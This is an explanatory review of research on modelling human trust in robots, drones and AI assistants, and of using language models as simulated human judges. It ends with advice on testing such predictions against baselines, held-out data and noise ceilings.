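Contagion is sometimes reasonable. If all four drones run the same software, a software failure in one is evidence about the other three, so a pilot who kept trusting them as much as before would be ignoring useful information.

### Near misses, severity and updates

Guo and Yang's model records every task as either a success or a failure. A drone that narrowly avoids a missile and completes its mission counts as a success, so predicted trust rises, although the operator may have been terrified. The team version accepts partial successes, so a researcher could count a near miss as half a success and half a failure. With totals of 11 and 4 and the same weights as before, predicted trust would fall from 0.73 to 11.5/17, or about 0.68. But the even split is arbitrary, because one operator may think the drone was lucky and another may be impressed that it escaped.

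All failures also have the same weight. In the example, a missed threat, a false alarm and a lost drone each add 3 to β. In principle, it is easy to make the weight depend on severity. If a blurred image had a weight of 1 and a lost drone a weight of 9, trust would fall from 0.73 to 0.69 after a blurred image and to 0.46 after a lost drone. Estimating these weights for each person is harder, because most operators will have seen very few serious failures. In Mator and Piper's design, pilots rate the severity of each error, which would at least show whether they agree.

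An agent's messages can affect trust as much as its results. Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette (2021), in *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect*, had people play an online search game with a robot and decide after each round whether to use its findings, before seeing its score. One robot did well in every round but warned that it would not identify targets accurately in the next one. The number of people using its findings fell from 23 to 13 after the first warning. Another robot lost points in every round but apologised and promised to do better, and the number using its findings rose from 10 to 18. A model that only counts successes and failures would have predicted the opposite in both cases. The results are preliminary, and people began to ignore the messages after about two rounds.

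*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) includes the robot's response to a failure as one influence on trust. In its model, the decision to use the robot also depends on how complex the delivery is, so a person can let the robot handle an easy job and take over a hard one without any change in trust. If the person makes the delivery by hand, there is no robot outcome to learn from. Similarly, an overseer's trust in a drone may stay low if they refuse every flight, because they never see it succeed.

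Over a long period, the model's most important assumption is that the agent's ability stays constant, which Guo and Yang list among their limitations. Suppose the operator in the worked case has seen 70 successes and 30 failures, giving totals of 76 and 94 and a trust of 0.45. An engineer then fixes the fault completely. The model predicts that the operator will need to see 144 flawless flights to reach a trust of 0.70, while a new operator starting at 6 and 4 will need only four.

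One remedy is to shrink both totals slightly before each update, for example by multiplying them by 0.95, so that recent flights count more. Another is to reset the totals when the agent changes, but this only makes sense if the operator knows about the change. When a supplier replaces the software without telling anyone, the operator's old trust carries over to what is effectively a new agent, even though past experience may be a poor guide to its actual risk.

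## Predicting from beliefs about the agent's ability and goals

Two people can watch the same drone flight and draw different conclusions. One may think the drone swerved to avoid a danger, and the other that it nearly lost control. To predict both judgments, a model has to represent what each person believes the drone can do and is trying to do.

*Hacking Nonverbal Communication Between Pedestrians and Vehicles in Virtual Reality* (2019) reports that pedestrians disagreed about why a virtual car had accelerated. Some thought it was reacting to them, while others thought it hadn't noticed them at first and had braked once it did. One participant reported high trust because the car braked immediately when it "saw" them.

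### Working backwards from a swerve

Researchers call this kind of reasoning inverse planning. The observer assumes that the agent acts rationally, then works backwards from its actions to the beliefs and goals that would explain them (*AutoToM*, 2025).

The observer needs some idea of how likely each action is for a given kind of agent. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses this formula:

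P(action | belief, goal) = exp(−β × cost of the action) / sum of exp(−β × cost) over all possible actions

The cost is what the agent would have to expend to reach its goal after taking that action, and β is how reliably the agent picks the lowest-cost action. If a drone can only swerve or hold its course, and swerving has a cost 1.39 units higher, it swerves 20% of the time when β is 1 and 1.5% when β is 3.

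Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each type of agent after an action:

P(type | action) = P(action | type) × P(type) / P(action)

Suppose two operators, Ana and Ben, consider only two types of drone: a skilled one that accepts risk and an unskilled one that is cautious. They see the drone swerve as it passes a radar post. Both expect the skilled type to swerve on 20% of such passes and the unskilled type on 60%, but Ana starts with a higher opinion of the drone. The figures are invented:

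| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Initial belief that the drone is skilled and accepts risk | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Skilled type and a swerve | 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16 | 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 |
| Unskilled type and a swerve | 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12 | 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 |
| Belief after the swerve | 0.16/0.28 ≈ 0.57 | 0.06/0.48 ≈ 0.13 |

The next job is a fixed route through a narrow valley, where the skilled type has a 5% chance of loss and the unskilled type 20%. If Ana and Ben each weight these chances by their own beliefs, Ana should judge the risk to be about 11% and Ben about 18%. If the drone is instead allowed to choose its own route past several missile posts, the type that accepts risk might have a 15% chance of loss and the cautious type 6%. Ana's estimate is again about 11%, but Ben's is 7%.

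Ben therefore thinks the valley is more dangerous than Ana does, but thinks letting the agent choose its own route is less dangerous than she does. A model can't represent this if it gives each operator a single level of trust and assumes that more trust always means less judged risk.

People can also disagree about what a swerve means. Suppose both operators start with a 0.5 belief that the drone is skilled, but Ben thinks that skilled drones swerve on 60% of passes and unskilled ones on 20%. The same swerve then lowers Ana's belief to 0.25 and raises Ben's to 0.75. The pedestrians may have differed in this way.

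### Handing control to a drone

With only two types of agent, any evidence of skill is also evidence of risk-taking. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) separated skill from risk-taking in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*. In their study, 400 people played an online game with one of four simulated drones, each either more or less capable and either risk-taking or cautious. In each round, the player could let the drone choose between two locations or give up points to choose for it.

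In the first task, the drone searched for targets. The capable drones succeeded 100% of the time in clear weather, 83% in rain and 66% in thunderstorms. The less capable ones succeeded 66% of the time in clear weather and never in rain or storms. Each drone picked the location with the highest expected utility, where the utility of a reward *o* was

*U*(*o*) = (1 − e^(−α*o*))/α

with α set to −0.2 for risk-taking drones and 0.8 for cautious ones. Suppose a capable drone can search for seven targets in clear weather or ten in a thunderstorm. The storm yields only 6.6 targets on average, but the risk-taking drone still goes there, because the expected utility is 21.1 compared with 15.3. For the cautious drone, the storm is worth 0.82 and the clear location 1.25.

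After five searches with visible outcomes, players moved on to two new tasks without visible outcomes. Mapping needed the same ability as searching, which was to take photographs in bad weather, but the choice was between wide coverage and accuracy. Fire-fighting needed a new ability, but the choice was between safer and riskier options, as in the searches.

Players could largely tell the drones apart. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the capable drones at 0.52 for ability and the less capable ones at 0.29. They rated the risk-taking drones at 0.66 for risk-taking and the cautious ones at 0.42. Among players who believed they were working with a robot, 53% to 70% picked the correct description out of four, depending on the drone.

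The less capable, cautious drone was the hardest to identify. This may be because it avoids bad weather, so players see few of the searches that would reveal its ability. Under Bayes' rule, a success in clear weather is weak evidence of ability, since a capable drone is only about 1.5 times as likely to succeed there as a less capable one, whereas a single success in rain proves that the drone is capable. An overseer would have the same problem judging a drone that only takes easy routes.

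To measure how beliefs carried over, Xie and colleagues calculated how far each player's ratings moved between searching and each new task. A smaller change means that more of the belief carried over:

| Belief | Change from searching to mapping | Change from searching to fire-fighting |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Beliefs about ability carried over better to the task that needed the same ability, and beliefs about risk-taking to the task with similar risks. One sentence in the paper states the second result in reverse, but the figures clearly support the version given here. The difference for ability is small, and part of every change is probably noise.

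Whether players handed over control also depended on what they would have chosen themselves. These are the probabilities that the researchers' fitted model gives for an average player who rates the drone's ability at 0.5:

| Player's own preference | Drone seems cautious (0.2) | Drone seems risk-taking (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Safer option | 81% | 60% |
| Riskier option | 48% | 77% |

Two players can therefore agree completely about what a drone is like and still make different decisions about it.

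The researchers told half of the players that another person was choosing the locations, although the same software made the choices for everyone. These players reported more trust and thought that their partner's decisions were more like their own. They did not hand over control significantly more often, but the experiment can't rule out a small effect.

### A tool or a teammate

People can also differ in what kind of thing they think a machine is. In a simulated security patrol, 118 students at an American university worked with a robot that labeled each of 24 street scenes safe or threatening. For half of the students, the robot supported its judgments with physical evidence, such as an X-ray image of a weapon. For the rest, it used psychological evidence, such as signs of stress in someone's face. The researchers expected students to see the robot as a tool when it gave physical evidence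 and as a teammate when it gave psychological evidence.

Students' trust in the robot depended mainly on whether its verdict matched the scene. They rated their trust at about 4 out of 5 when the robot judged a calm street to be safe or a street with broken windows and angry people to be threatening, and at about 2.5 when the verdict contradicted the scene.

This roughly matches Bayes' rule. Suppose the robot is right 80% of the time whether or not there is a threat. If one in ten calm streets contains a threat, a warning on a calm street has a 31% chance of being correct. If seven in ten run-down streets contain one, a warning there has a 90% chance. But the students may have used the simpler rule of trusting the robot when it agreed with them. They never learned whether it was right, and the researchers didn't compare their ratings with calculated probabilities. The clearest mismatches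 also came from only two scenes, a calm street that the robot called threatening and a dangerous street that it called safe.

Average trust was similar with both kinds of evidence, but different attitudes predicted how much students trusted the robot. Students who already had confidence in robots' psychological judgments trusted the robot more when it cited psychological evidence (a correlation of 0.42), but not when it cited physical evidence (−0.10). With physical evidence, students who thought that automation either works perfectly or is useless tended to trust the robot less (−0.41). This correlation was weaker with psychological evidence (−0.14), but the difference between the two correlations was not statistically significant.

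The "tool" and "teammate" labels are the researchers' interpretation. Students rated how far the robot was making psychological judgments, averaging 3.24 out of 5 with psychological evidence and 2.81 with physical evidence. Many of them may therefore have thought of the robot in much the same way in both conditions.

### From one task to another

Overseers often have to judge an agent on a task they have never seen it do. *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2018) showed 32 people a household robot or a simulated self-driving car performing two tasks, then asked how much they trusted it to do others. For the household robot, people's trust in it to do a new task differed from their trust in it to do the observed one by an average of 0.28 points on a seven-point scale when both were the same kind of task, such as picking up objects. The difference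 was 1.78 points when one task was picking up objects and the other was moving around a room.

Trust also transferred more easily to simpler tasks. Among people who saw the car succeed, trust differed by 1.25 points between the observed task and an easier one, and by 2.43 points between the observed task and a harder one. Someone who sees a car reverse into a tight space will probably trust it to park in an empty lot, but not the other way round.

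Soh and colleagues therefore model trust as a function of the task. In their Bayesian version, each task is a point in a space learned from its description in words, and a success or failure affects trust in nearby tasks most. In simplified form, the similarity of two tasks is

similarity = exp(−distance²)

so tasks 0.5 units apart have a similarity of 0.78, and tasks 2 units apart have a similarity of 0.02. Similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why trust transfers more easily to simpler tasks. The researchers add a starting level of trust for each task to account for its difficulty. They also built a neural network that doesn't assume people follow Bayes' rule, and a hybrid of the two. They report that these models predicted trust in new tasks and among new people better than earlier models with a single trust value.

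### Generalising from a few answers

Language models (programs that generate text) make this problem much larger, because people use the same program for thousands of different tasks. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied what they call the human generalization function:

*b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*)

Researchers measured a person's belief that model *f* will answer question *x* correctly after the person has seen its answer to question *x*′. They collected 18,972 examples covering 79 kinds of task. Each participant estimated the chance of a correct answer to *x*, saw how a model had answered *x*′, and then revised the estimate.

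Most randomly chosen pairs of questions produced no change in belief. The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would. It scored 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of the pairs. A model given only whether the answer to *x*′ was correct scored 0.60. The test was probably easier than real use, because the researchers chose its pairs from those that an earlier version of BERT had rated most and least likely to change beliefs. BERT also predicted only whether a belief would change, not by how much.

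Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. Across 10,000 pairs, the average predicted chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

A more capable model can do worse in practice if people generalise wrongly from what they have seen it do. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that both do arithmetic perfectly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model's successes may give it every kind of mathematics problem, and so get more wrong answers than a user who gives the first model only arithmetic.

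They looked for this effect in eight language models, using BERT's estimates of what people would believe. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when users needed to be only 50% confident before relying on an answer, but worst when they needed to be 99% confident. The gap at 99% was small (0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the best model). The models are also old, so the result is better evidence that such a reversal can happen than that it happens with current models.

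One explanation is that people expect machines to find the same things difficult as humans do. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux which found that people expect this of language models. If a drone can fly quickly through a narrow gap, its operator might wrongly assume it can also recognise a civilian vehicle, because a human pilot could do both.

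*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested whether people's beliefs about an AI assistant carry over between unrelated jobs. In the study, 240 people used the same simulated assistant for three jobs. It was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. People whose estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one job started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher.

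Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational, because a rational user would start afresh with each unrelated job. That seems too strict, because the same assistant gave all the answers, so its performance at one job could be some evidence of its general quality. Some of the correlation may also arise because some people are optimistic about every machine. But the assistant's actual accuracy at the previous job also predicted people's starting estimates when the analysis left out their earlier beliefs. The experimenters set that accuracy and randomised the order of the jobs, so optimism can't explain this result.

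Within each job, people changed their estimates in the right direction but by only about half as much as Bayes' rule required. The researchers calculated the required change from each person's own forecast of how one right or wrong answer would affect their estimate. For example, if someone starts at 70% and their forecasts imply that they hold this estimate as firmly as if it came from ten earlier observations, Bayes' rule gives 63.6% after one error. A typical participant would move only to about 66.7%.

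### Costs and benefits of modelling beliefs

Belief models are hard to fit because different beliefs can produce the same judgment. If Ana sees a drone swerve and then says there is a 25% chance that it is skilled, she may have started at 50% and taken the swerve as a bad sign, or she may have started at 25% and thought the swerve meant nothing. The researcher can't tell which from a rating after the flight, so they also have to ask for her opinion beforehand. Even then, they need to know what she thinks each type of drone would do in each situation.

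The amount of data required also grows quickly. Vafa and colleagues needed nearly 19,000 examples to study how people generalise from a single answer. They modelled people as a group, so their method would predict the same change for Ana and Ben.

In the delegation game, a model with separate beliefs about the drone's ability and risk-taking fitted players' decisions much better than one that used only their overall trust, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. But the trust-only model also left out which option the player preferred, which may account for some of the improvement. The comparison didn't test the models on new decisions.

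For a drone that flies the same patrol every day, its distance from threats and a record of past flights may predict an operator's judgments well enough. The operator's beliefs about the drone's ability and goals matter more when the drone gets a new job or when two overseers with the same information disagree. Even then, a researcher may not need a full Bayesian model. Xie and colleagues asked players how capable the drone seemed, how risk-taking it seemed, and which option they would choose themselves. An operator could answer the same three questions before a flight.

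## Using language models to stand in for human judges

Every judgment model described so far needs ratings or choices from real people, sometimes thousands of them. A language model has been trained on a vast amount of text, including people's accounts of what frightens or reassures them, so a researcher can use one to predict how people would judge a situation before collecting any new data.

The researcher first presents the situation in a form the model can process, such as a written description, a picture or a series of video frames. The researcher then asks the model for a judgment, ideally with the same wording and scale that human participants see. The prompt may also include a persona, a short description of the person whose answer the model should give. In the notation of the first section, the description of the situation stands in for *x* and the persona for *h*. Finally, the researcher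 compares the model's answers with those of people who judged the same situations.

For the two drone routes, the description might give each route's distance from the air-defence post and its number of exposed segments. The persona might be an operator who lost a drone in the same valley yesterday. The researcher can take a single rating from the model, or use the probability it gives each point on the scale to estimate how people's ratings would vary.

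### 500 personas on the streets of Seoul

*Robots in the City* applies this procedure to perceived safety. The researchers took pictures of three streets in Seoul and used GPT-5.6 Sol to create day and night versions of each, with no robot, a delivery robot or a humanoid robot. Two models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma4-26B, then compared images of the same street at the same time of day. For each pair, they gave a reason and picked the image that looked safer.

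Each model did this for 500 personas, balanced by gender, age, income and region, with 18 comparisons per persona. Twenty-five people made the same 18 comparisons. The researchers matched each person with ten personas of the same gender and age group, which gave these results:

| Image chosen as safer | People | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot over no robot | 59% | 53% | 48% |
| Humanoid over no robot | 28% | 13% | 37% |
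| Humanoid over delivery robot | 24% | 4% | 7% |

Like most of the people, both models usually chose the delivery robot over the humanoid. But the models almost never chose the humanoid, while people chose it about a quarter of the time.

People and models all chose robots more often at night. People's preference for the humanoid over an empty street rose from 19% by day to 37% at night, but Gemma's rose from 8% to 65%. A city that relied on Gemma would conclude that most people feel safer with a humanoid on a dark street, but most of these respondents did not. The instructions said the humanoid patrols for security and helps pedestrians, and Gemma's reasons for choosing it were almost all about protection. People read the same description, but one woman in her 20s still said meeting a humanoid on a street at night would be very scary.

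The personas also showed an age trend that nobody could check against the human responses. With Qwen, the share choosing the delivery robot over an empty street fell from 54% for the youngest personas to 26% for the oldest, and Gemma showed a similar decline. Older Koreans may feel this way, but the human respondents were all in their 20s, 30s or 50s.

Although Qwen's average was fairly close to people's, its answers for individual personas were also unstable. When the researchers repeated a comparison between the delivery robot and the empty street with the two images swapped, Qwen made the same choice for the same persona only 52% of the time. Random choices at its overall rate of 45% would match about 50% of the time.

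### Earlier tests with robots

In *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, Zhang and Soh (2023) tested two older models without training them on the task. One test used Soh and colleagues' data on how trust carries over between tasks. The prompt gave a participant's initial trust ratings and described what the robot then did, and the model predicted the participant's new ratings.

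One model, a version of GPT-3.5, had an average error of 0.158, compared with 0.159 for a model that Soh and colleagues had built for the task. The other, FLAN-T5, had an error of 0.211 because it tended to repeat the initial rating. After Zhang and Soh reworded the prompt, FLAN-T5's error fell to 0.165. Assuming that trust never changes also gives an error of roughly 0.211, so even the best models reduced that error by only about a quarter.

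The models did much worse when a judgment depended on space. Zhang and Soh found 56 household scenes in which a robot's cleaning clearly intruded on someone's personal space but the GPT-3.5 model had called it appropriate. They asked both models directly whether the robot intruded, and both were wrong every time. Asking the GPT-3.5 model to reason step by step produced only 15 correct answers. In one wrong answer, it gave the nearest person's distance from the robot as 0.53 m but concluded that a 2 m working area would not reach them. A model that makes such mistakes can't be relied on to predict how people will judge a drone flying near them.

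A language model's predictions could still be useful for simpler decisions. Zhang and Soh used GPT-3.5 to plan how a robot arm should pass four kitchen utensils to a person. Participants watched the robot on video and chose whether to let it pass each utensil or fetch the utensil themselves. The robot always dropped the knife, so the planner made it fumble the scissors first if the participant seemed too trusting. With this planner, 9 of 32 participants let the robot pass the knife, compared with 21 of 33 when the planner didn't account for trust.

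The model made its mistakes on physical details. Five participants fetched the whisk themselves, so the model predicted that they would also refuse the robot's help with the knife. But they accepted the help, explaining that the knife's handle was more like that of the spatula, which the robot had already passed successfully.

Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, compared GPT-4's ratings with those of participants in three studies. In two of them, the ratings correlated strongly: 0.82 for what a robot should say or do after events such as a mistake, and 0.83 for how desirable, intentional and surprising a robot's behaviour was. The third study measured how these judgments change when a human does the same thing as a robot. GPT-4's correlation with people was then 0.64 for intention, 0.20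 for desirability and 0.03 for surprise, because it tended to give the same score whether a human or a robot was acting.

GPT-4 also gave inflated ratings. When it judged whether a robot should say what was happening or what it would do next, its ratings averaged 1.8 points above people's on a five-point scale. A rank correlation can't detect this inflation. Suppose people rate the safety of three drone routes as 1, 2 and 3, and the model rates them as 3, 4 and 5. The rank correlation is a perfect 1, but if overseers approve any route rated 3 or higher, the model predicts that they will approve all three routes when they will approve only the third.

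Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step lowered its average correlations by 0.12 to 0.24. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest that these judgments depend on intuition and personal preference, which logical reasoning may not reproduce.

GPT-4 did even worse when it received video frames and dialogue instead of written descriptions. Its correlation in the first study fell from 0.82 to 0.57, and it described only half of the clips correctly. It missed inefficient movements and a robot that drove so close to people that they had to step aside. It received only one frame every three seconds, which would also hide most of the wobble in a drone's flight.

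### What newer models have changed

These models are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. More recent work shows that models can follow a moving scene well enough to reproduce some average human responses. In *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to cross a road in front of a real driverless car. The car either stopped or drove on, and it signalled which it would do with a light strip, with animated eyes or not at all.

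The researchers also created 20 personas from questionnaires the same people had filled in two weeks earlier. They gave one-second clips of the car to a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, and after each clip the model output a decision to walk or stop.

| Measure | People: average (standard deviation) | Personas: average (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Time of crossing, in seconds | 5.07 (1.67) | 5.25 (0.72) |
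| Trust in the car, from 1 to 5 | 3.03 (1.07) | 2.97 (0.96) |
| Confidence in own decision, from 1 to 5 | 3.50 (1.05) | 4.53 (0.50) |

The personas' average crossing times and trust ratings were close to people's, but their crossing times varied less than half as much. The narrower spread matters because the people most at risk are often the unusual ones. If crossing times followed a normal distribution (the real ones didn't quite), about 11% of human crossings would begin within the first three seconds, compared with only 0.1% of the personas' crossings.

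The personas also missed unusual interpretations. Two of the 20 people thought the car's eyes showed where it would drive, when they were meant to show whether it had noticed the pedestrian. Three weren't sure whether a green light was for them or for the car. Neither misunderstanding was among the themes the researchers found in the personas' answers, although either could lead someone to step in front of a moving car.

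The wording of the personas had a large effect. When Gui and colleagues listed a person's questionnaire answers in the prompt, some personas never crossed the street. One refused to cross on a green light because its "neuroticism score" was low. The researchers rewrote the instructions until the personas behaved more variably and gave reasons that made sense. This was reasonable, but it means some of the variety in the results came from their choice of prompt. They also compared the personas with people only as groups, so the study doesn't show whether a persona predicts the particular person it imitates.

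A model that recognises unsafe situations well may still be poor at predicting what people judge to be unsafe. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) tests whether three vision-language models can recognise when a robot is unsafe. It finds that they differ substantially, and that adding readings from the robot's sensors can help. This tests actual safety, which can differ from judged safety. For example, if a prompt gives the chance of loss on each segment of the two drone routes, a capable model may multiply the probabilities correctly and call the far route riskier, but an operator who looks at the map will probably call the other route riskier.

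### Blame for driverless cars

Language models can reproduce some human biases. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share people's tendency to blame driverless cars more than human drivers for the same harm. They wrote a new crash story so that the models could not have seen it in training. In the story, a vehicle swerves to avoid another one, loses control and kills a pedestrian. The 259 human participants and the two models rated blame from 1 to 10:

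| | Human driver | Driverless car | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.24 | 6.73 | 1.49 |
| GPT-4 | 3.80 | 6.72 | 2.92 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.35 | 6.38 | 1.03 |

Both models' ratings put more blame on the car, as people's did, but the difference was twice as large in GPT-4's ratings as in people's. Measured in standard deviations, it was five times as large (3.05 against 0.59), because GPT-4's ratings varied much less.

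Chu and colleagues leave open whether the extra blame is a mistake, since people may reasonably hold new technology to a higher standard. The question about the car also covered its manufacturer, so participants may have been blaming the company.

The models' answers did not match people's on all of the beliefs that might explain the blame. In stories where the cause was bad luck, such as a falling tree, American participants in earlier research had rated a driverless car's action as more intentional than a human driver's. GPT-4 rated it as less intentional, usually explaining that cars have no intentions. A researcher who used GPT-4 to fill in the beliefs in an inverse-planning model could therefore predict blame roughly correctly from beliefs that differ from people's.

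A model can also underestimate an effect. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used a game in which a player decides how much of $10 to send to a stranger, who receives three times that amount. People sent an average of $6.00 when the stranger could return some of the money and $3.60 when they couldn't. GPT-4 sent $6.90 and $6.30, so the difference was in the right direction but a quarter of the size. Gemma's estimate of the effect of night on people's preference for the humanoid was three times too large, so no single correction would fix both models' errors.

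### Models trained on human choices

One possible remedy is to train a language model on what people do. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained Meta's Llama 3.1 on people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. They report that, in almost every experiment, the model predicted the choices of people left out of the training data better than specialised psychological models did.

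Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) object in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that predicting a person's next choice is much easier than simulating a whole participant. Suppose someone chooses option A 54 times and then option B 46 times. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But a simulation that starts with A and follows this rule never switches to B.

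They tested Centaur on a similar task, in which one option paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds reversed after 50 turns. Centaur predicted individual choices better than the ordinary Llama model did, though these choices came from a standard learning model rather than from people. When it had to continue from its own earlier choices, it adapted to the reversal less well than Llama, and in some runs it never switched. On a card-sorting test outside its training, it was worse than a specialised model at both prediction and simulation.

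The same problem could arise with a simulated drone overseer. Someone who approved the last ten flights will probably approve the next, so a model that sees those approvals can score well without representing how a crash affects trust. A better test is to run the model through a whole series of flights, showing it its own earlier decisions instead of the person's, and check whether it becomes more cautious after a crash, as people do.

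Other critics doubt that Centaur explains anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour without proposing any mechanism of thought, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's outputs doesn't show that a system works as people do. Namazova and colleagues reply in effect that a simulator that reproduces behaviour doesn't need to explain it. That seems right for predicting safety judgments, though it is harder to say when the predictions will fail without a known mechanism.

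### When to use real people

The main argument for simulated judges is that they cost less than human ones. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used Centaur to simulate 50 experiments, each with 25 participants who made about 96 choices apiece. Simulating these roughly 120,000 choices took an estimated 24 hours on a single processor. According to the paper's title, theories developed from this simulated data can generalise to humans, and the researchers checked them against ten human experiments. A researcher with 1,000 possible drone routes could use a model to pick a few dozen where judged and actual safety might differ, then show those to people. The set should also include some randomly chosen routes, because the model may overlook the ones it gets wrong.

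Simulated participants can also help test a questionnaire. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) generates groups of 50 and examines their reasoning to see whether they all interpret a question the same way. This might expose an ambiguous term such as "the system" before any operator answers. The method would be less useful for finding rare misunderstandings, given what Gui and colleagues' personas missed.

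A large simulated sample can be mistaken for strong evidence about the public. In the Seoul study, Qwen chose the humanoid over the delivery robot in 4% of 3,000 comparisons, while real people chose it in 24%. If Qwen's answers were independent, the margin of error on its figure would be less than one percentage point. Adding personas only makes the estimate of Qwen's choices more precise. The finding can also change with the model. *UnexpectedParrots* describes earlier work in which different models gave significantly different responses to the same instructions.

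A reasonable rule is that any claim about what people think or will do needs real participants, unless the same model and prompt have already matched people on that measure, for that group and in that kind of situation. The match must be tested on judgments that were not used to choose the prompt. It must also cover whatever the claim is about. For example, a model's match to the average judgment is not evidence that it can predict how many people will misread a signal.

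By this rule, Gui and colleagues' personas are promising for estimating average trust in that car among similar young adults, but not for identifying the pedestrians who will misunderstand its eyes. None of these comparisons involved drone operators in contested space. A model can help researchers choose which routes to show these operators, but they need to ask the operators themselves to find out how often they will refuse the near route.

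## Testing whether the predictions are right

Suppose a company offers a drone unit a model that predicts how dangerous operators will find a route, and reports that its predictions have a correlation of 0.72 with operators' ratings. To decide whether to accept the model, the unit also needs to know how well a trivial rule would have done and the highest score any model could have reached. The unit should settle the details of the test before seeing any results, because it is easy to find a flattering score afterwards.

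### Baselines

The simplest baseline predicts the average rating for every route. Another uses only the distance from the threat, since operators may respond mostly to that. If people rate the same agent repeatedly, a third baseline predicts that each person will repeat their last rating. The test in which Guo and Yang's Beta model had an error of 0.072 did not include this comparison.

Actual risk is another useful baseline. If the simulator's loss estimates predict the ratings as well as the company's model does, the model may be predicting actual risk rather than how people judge it.

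Here are invented results for 60 new routes. Ten operators rated each route from 1 to 7, and the average ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2. The errors assume that the unit rescales each predictor to fit the ratings as well as possible:

| Predictor | Correlation with the average rating | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same average for every route | None | 1.20 |
| Actual risk alone | 0.45 | 1.07 |
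| Distance alone | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| The company's model | 0.72 | 0.83 |

The company's model has the smallest error, but a rule that uses only distance achieves about two-thirds of the model's improvement over the constant guess. With 60 routes, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.72 runs from about 0.57 to 0.82. The unit should therefore compare the model with the distance rule on the same routes, then resample the routes many times to check whether the difference in error persists.

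Some researchers use random guessing as their baseline, which is too easy to beat. If ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5, a random guess is off by 1.6 points on average, while guessing 3 every time is off by only 1.2.

### New routes and new people

The test routes must be new to the model. Suppose 40 operators each rate the same 100 routes, and the researcher sets aside a random fifth of the 4,000 ratings for testing. Almost every test route will then also have about 32 ratings in the training data. A model could score well by memorising each route's average rating, but those averages would not help it predict ratings for a new route.

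To prevent this, the researcher has to hold out whole routes, along with their near-copies. For example, two flights through the same valley at 20 and 22 m/s should both be in the training set or both be in the test set.

Holding out all of a person's ratings matters for a similar reason. Some operators rate everything as dangerous, and a model trained on some of their ratings can use this habit to predict the rest. That is fine if the unit will use the model on the same operators. If the unit will use it on new recruits, the model should be tested on people whose ratings it was not trained on. The hardest test is predicting how new people rate new routes.

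### Choosing the score

Correlation doesn't reveal inflated ratings, such as those GPT-4 gave robots' behaviour, so the unit should also measure the typical error.

For approvals and refusals, the usual score is the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the operator actually did. Higher (less negative) values are better. Suppose operators refuse 20 of 100 flights:

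| Model's predicted chance of refusal | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| 20% for every flight | −0.50 |
| 60% for the refused flights, 10% for the others | −0.19 |
| 1% for every flight | −0.93 |

The first and last models would both predict approval every time, so both are right 80% of the time. Their log-likelihoods differ because log-likelihood heavily penalises confident mistakes.

Studies of robots often use the F1 score instead. It runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of actual cases that the model flags. It also needs to be compared with a baseline, because if half of all ratings are low, labelling every case "low" gives an F1 of 0.67 for that category.

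### The noise ceiling

Operators disagree with each other, so even a perfect model of the average operator would not match the average of ten people's ratings exactly. The noise ceiling is the best score we can expect from such a model.

To estimate it, the researcher randomly divides the ten operators into two groups of five, averages each group's ratings of every route, and correlates the two sets of averages. Suppose the correlation, averaged over many random divisions, is 0.68. The Spearman–Brown formula converts this into the reliability of all ten operators' average:

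reliability = 2 × 0.68/(1 + 0.68) ≈ 0.81

The ceiling is √0.81 = 0.90. The company's model reaches 0.72/0.90, or 80%, of that ceiling. It explains 0.80², or 64%, of the variation a perfect model could explain.

Researchers don't all calculate the ceiling this way. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses the reliability itself, which would make the ceiling 0.81 and put the same model at 89% of it. *SCRIBE* (2026), a paper on representations of meaning, explains why the square root is correct. The reliability is the correlation expected between two groups of raters of the same size, both of which make random errors. A perfect model has no such errors, so it should correlate better with a group than another group would.

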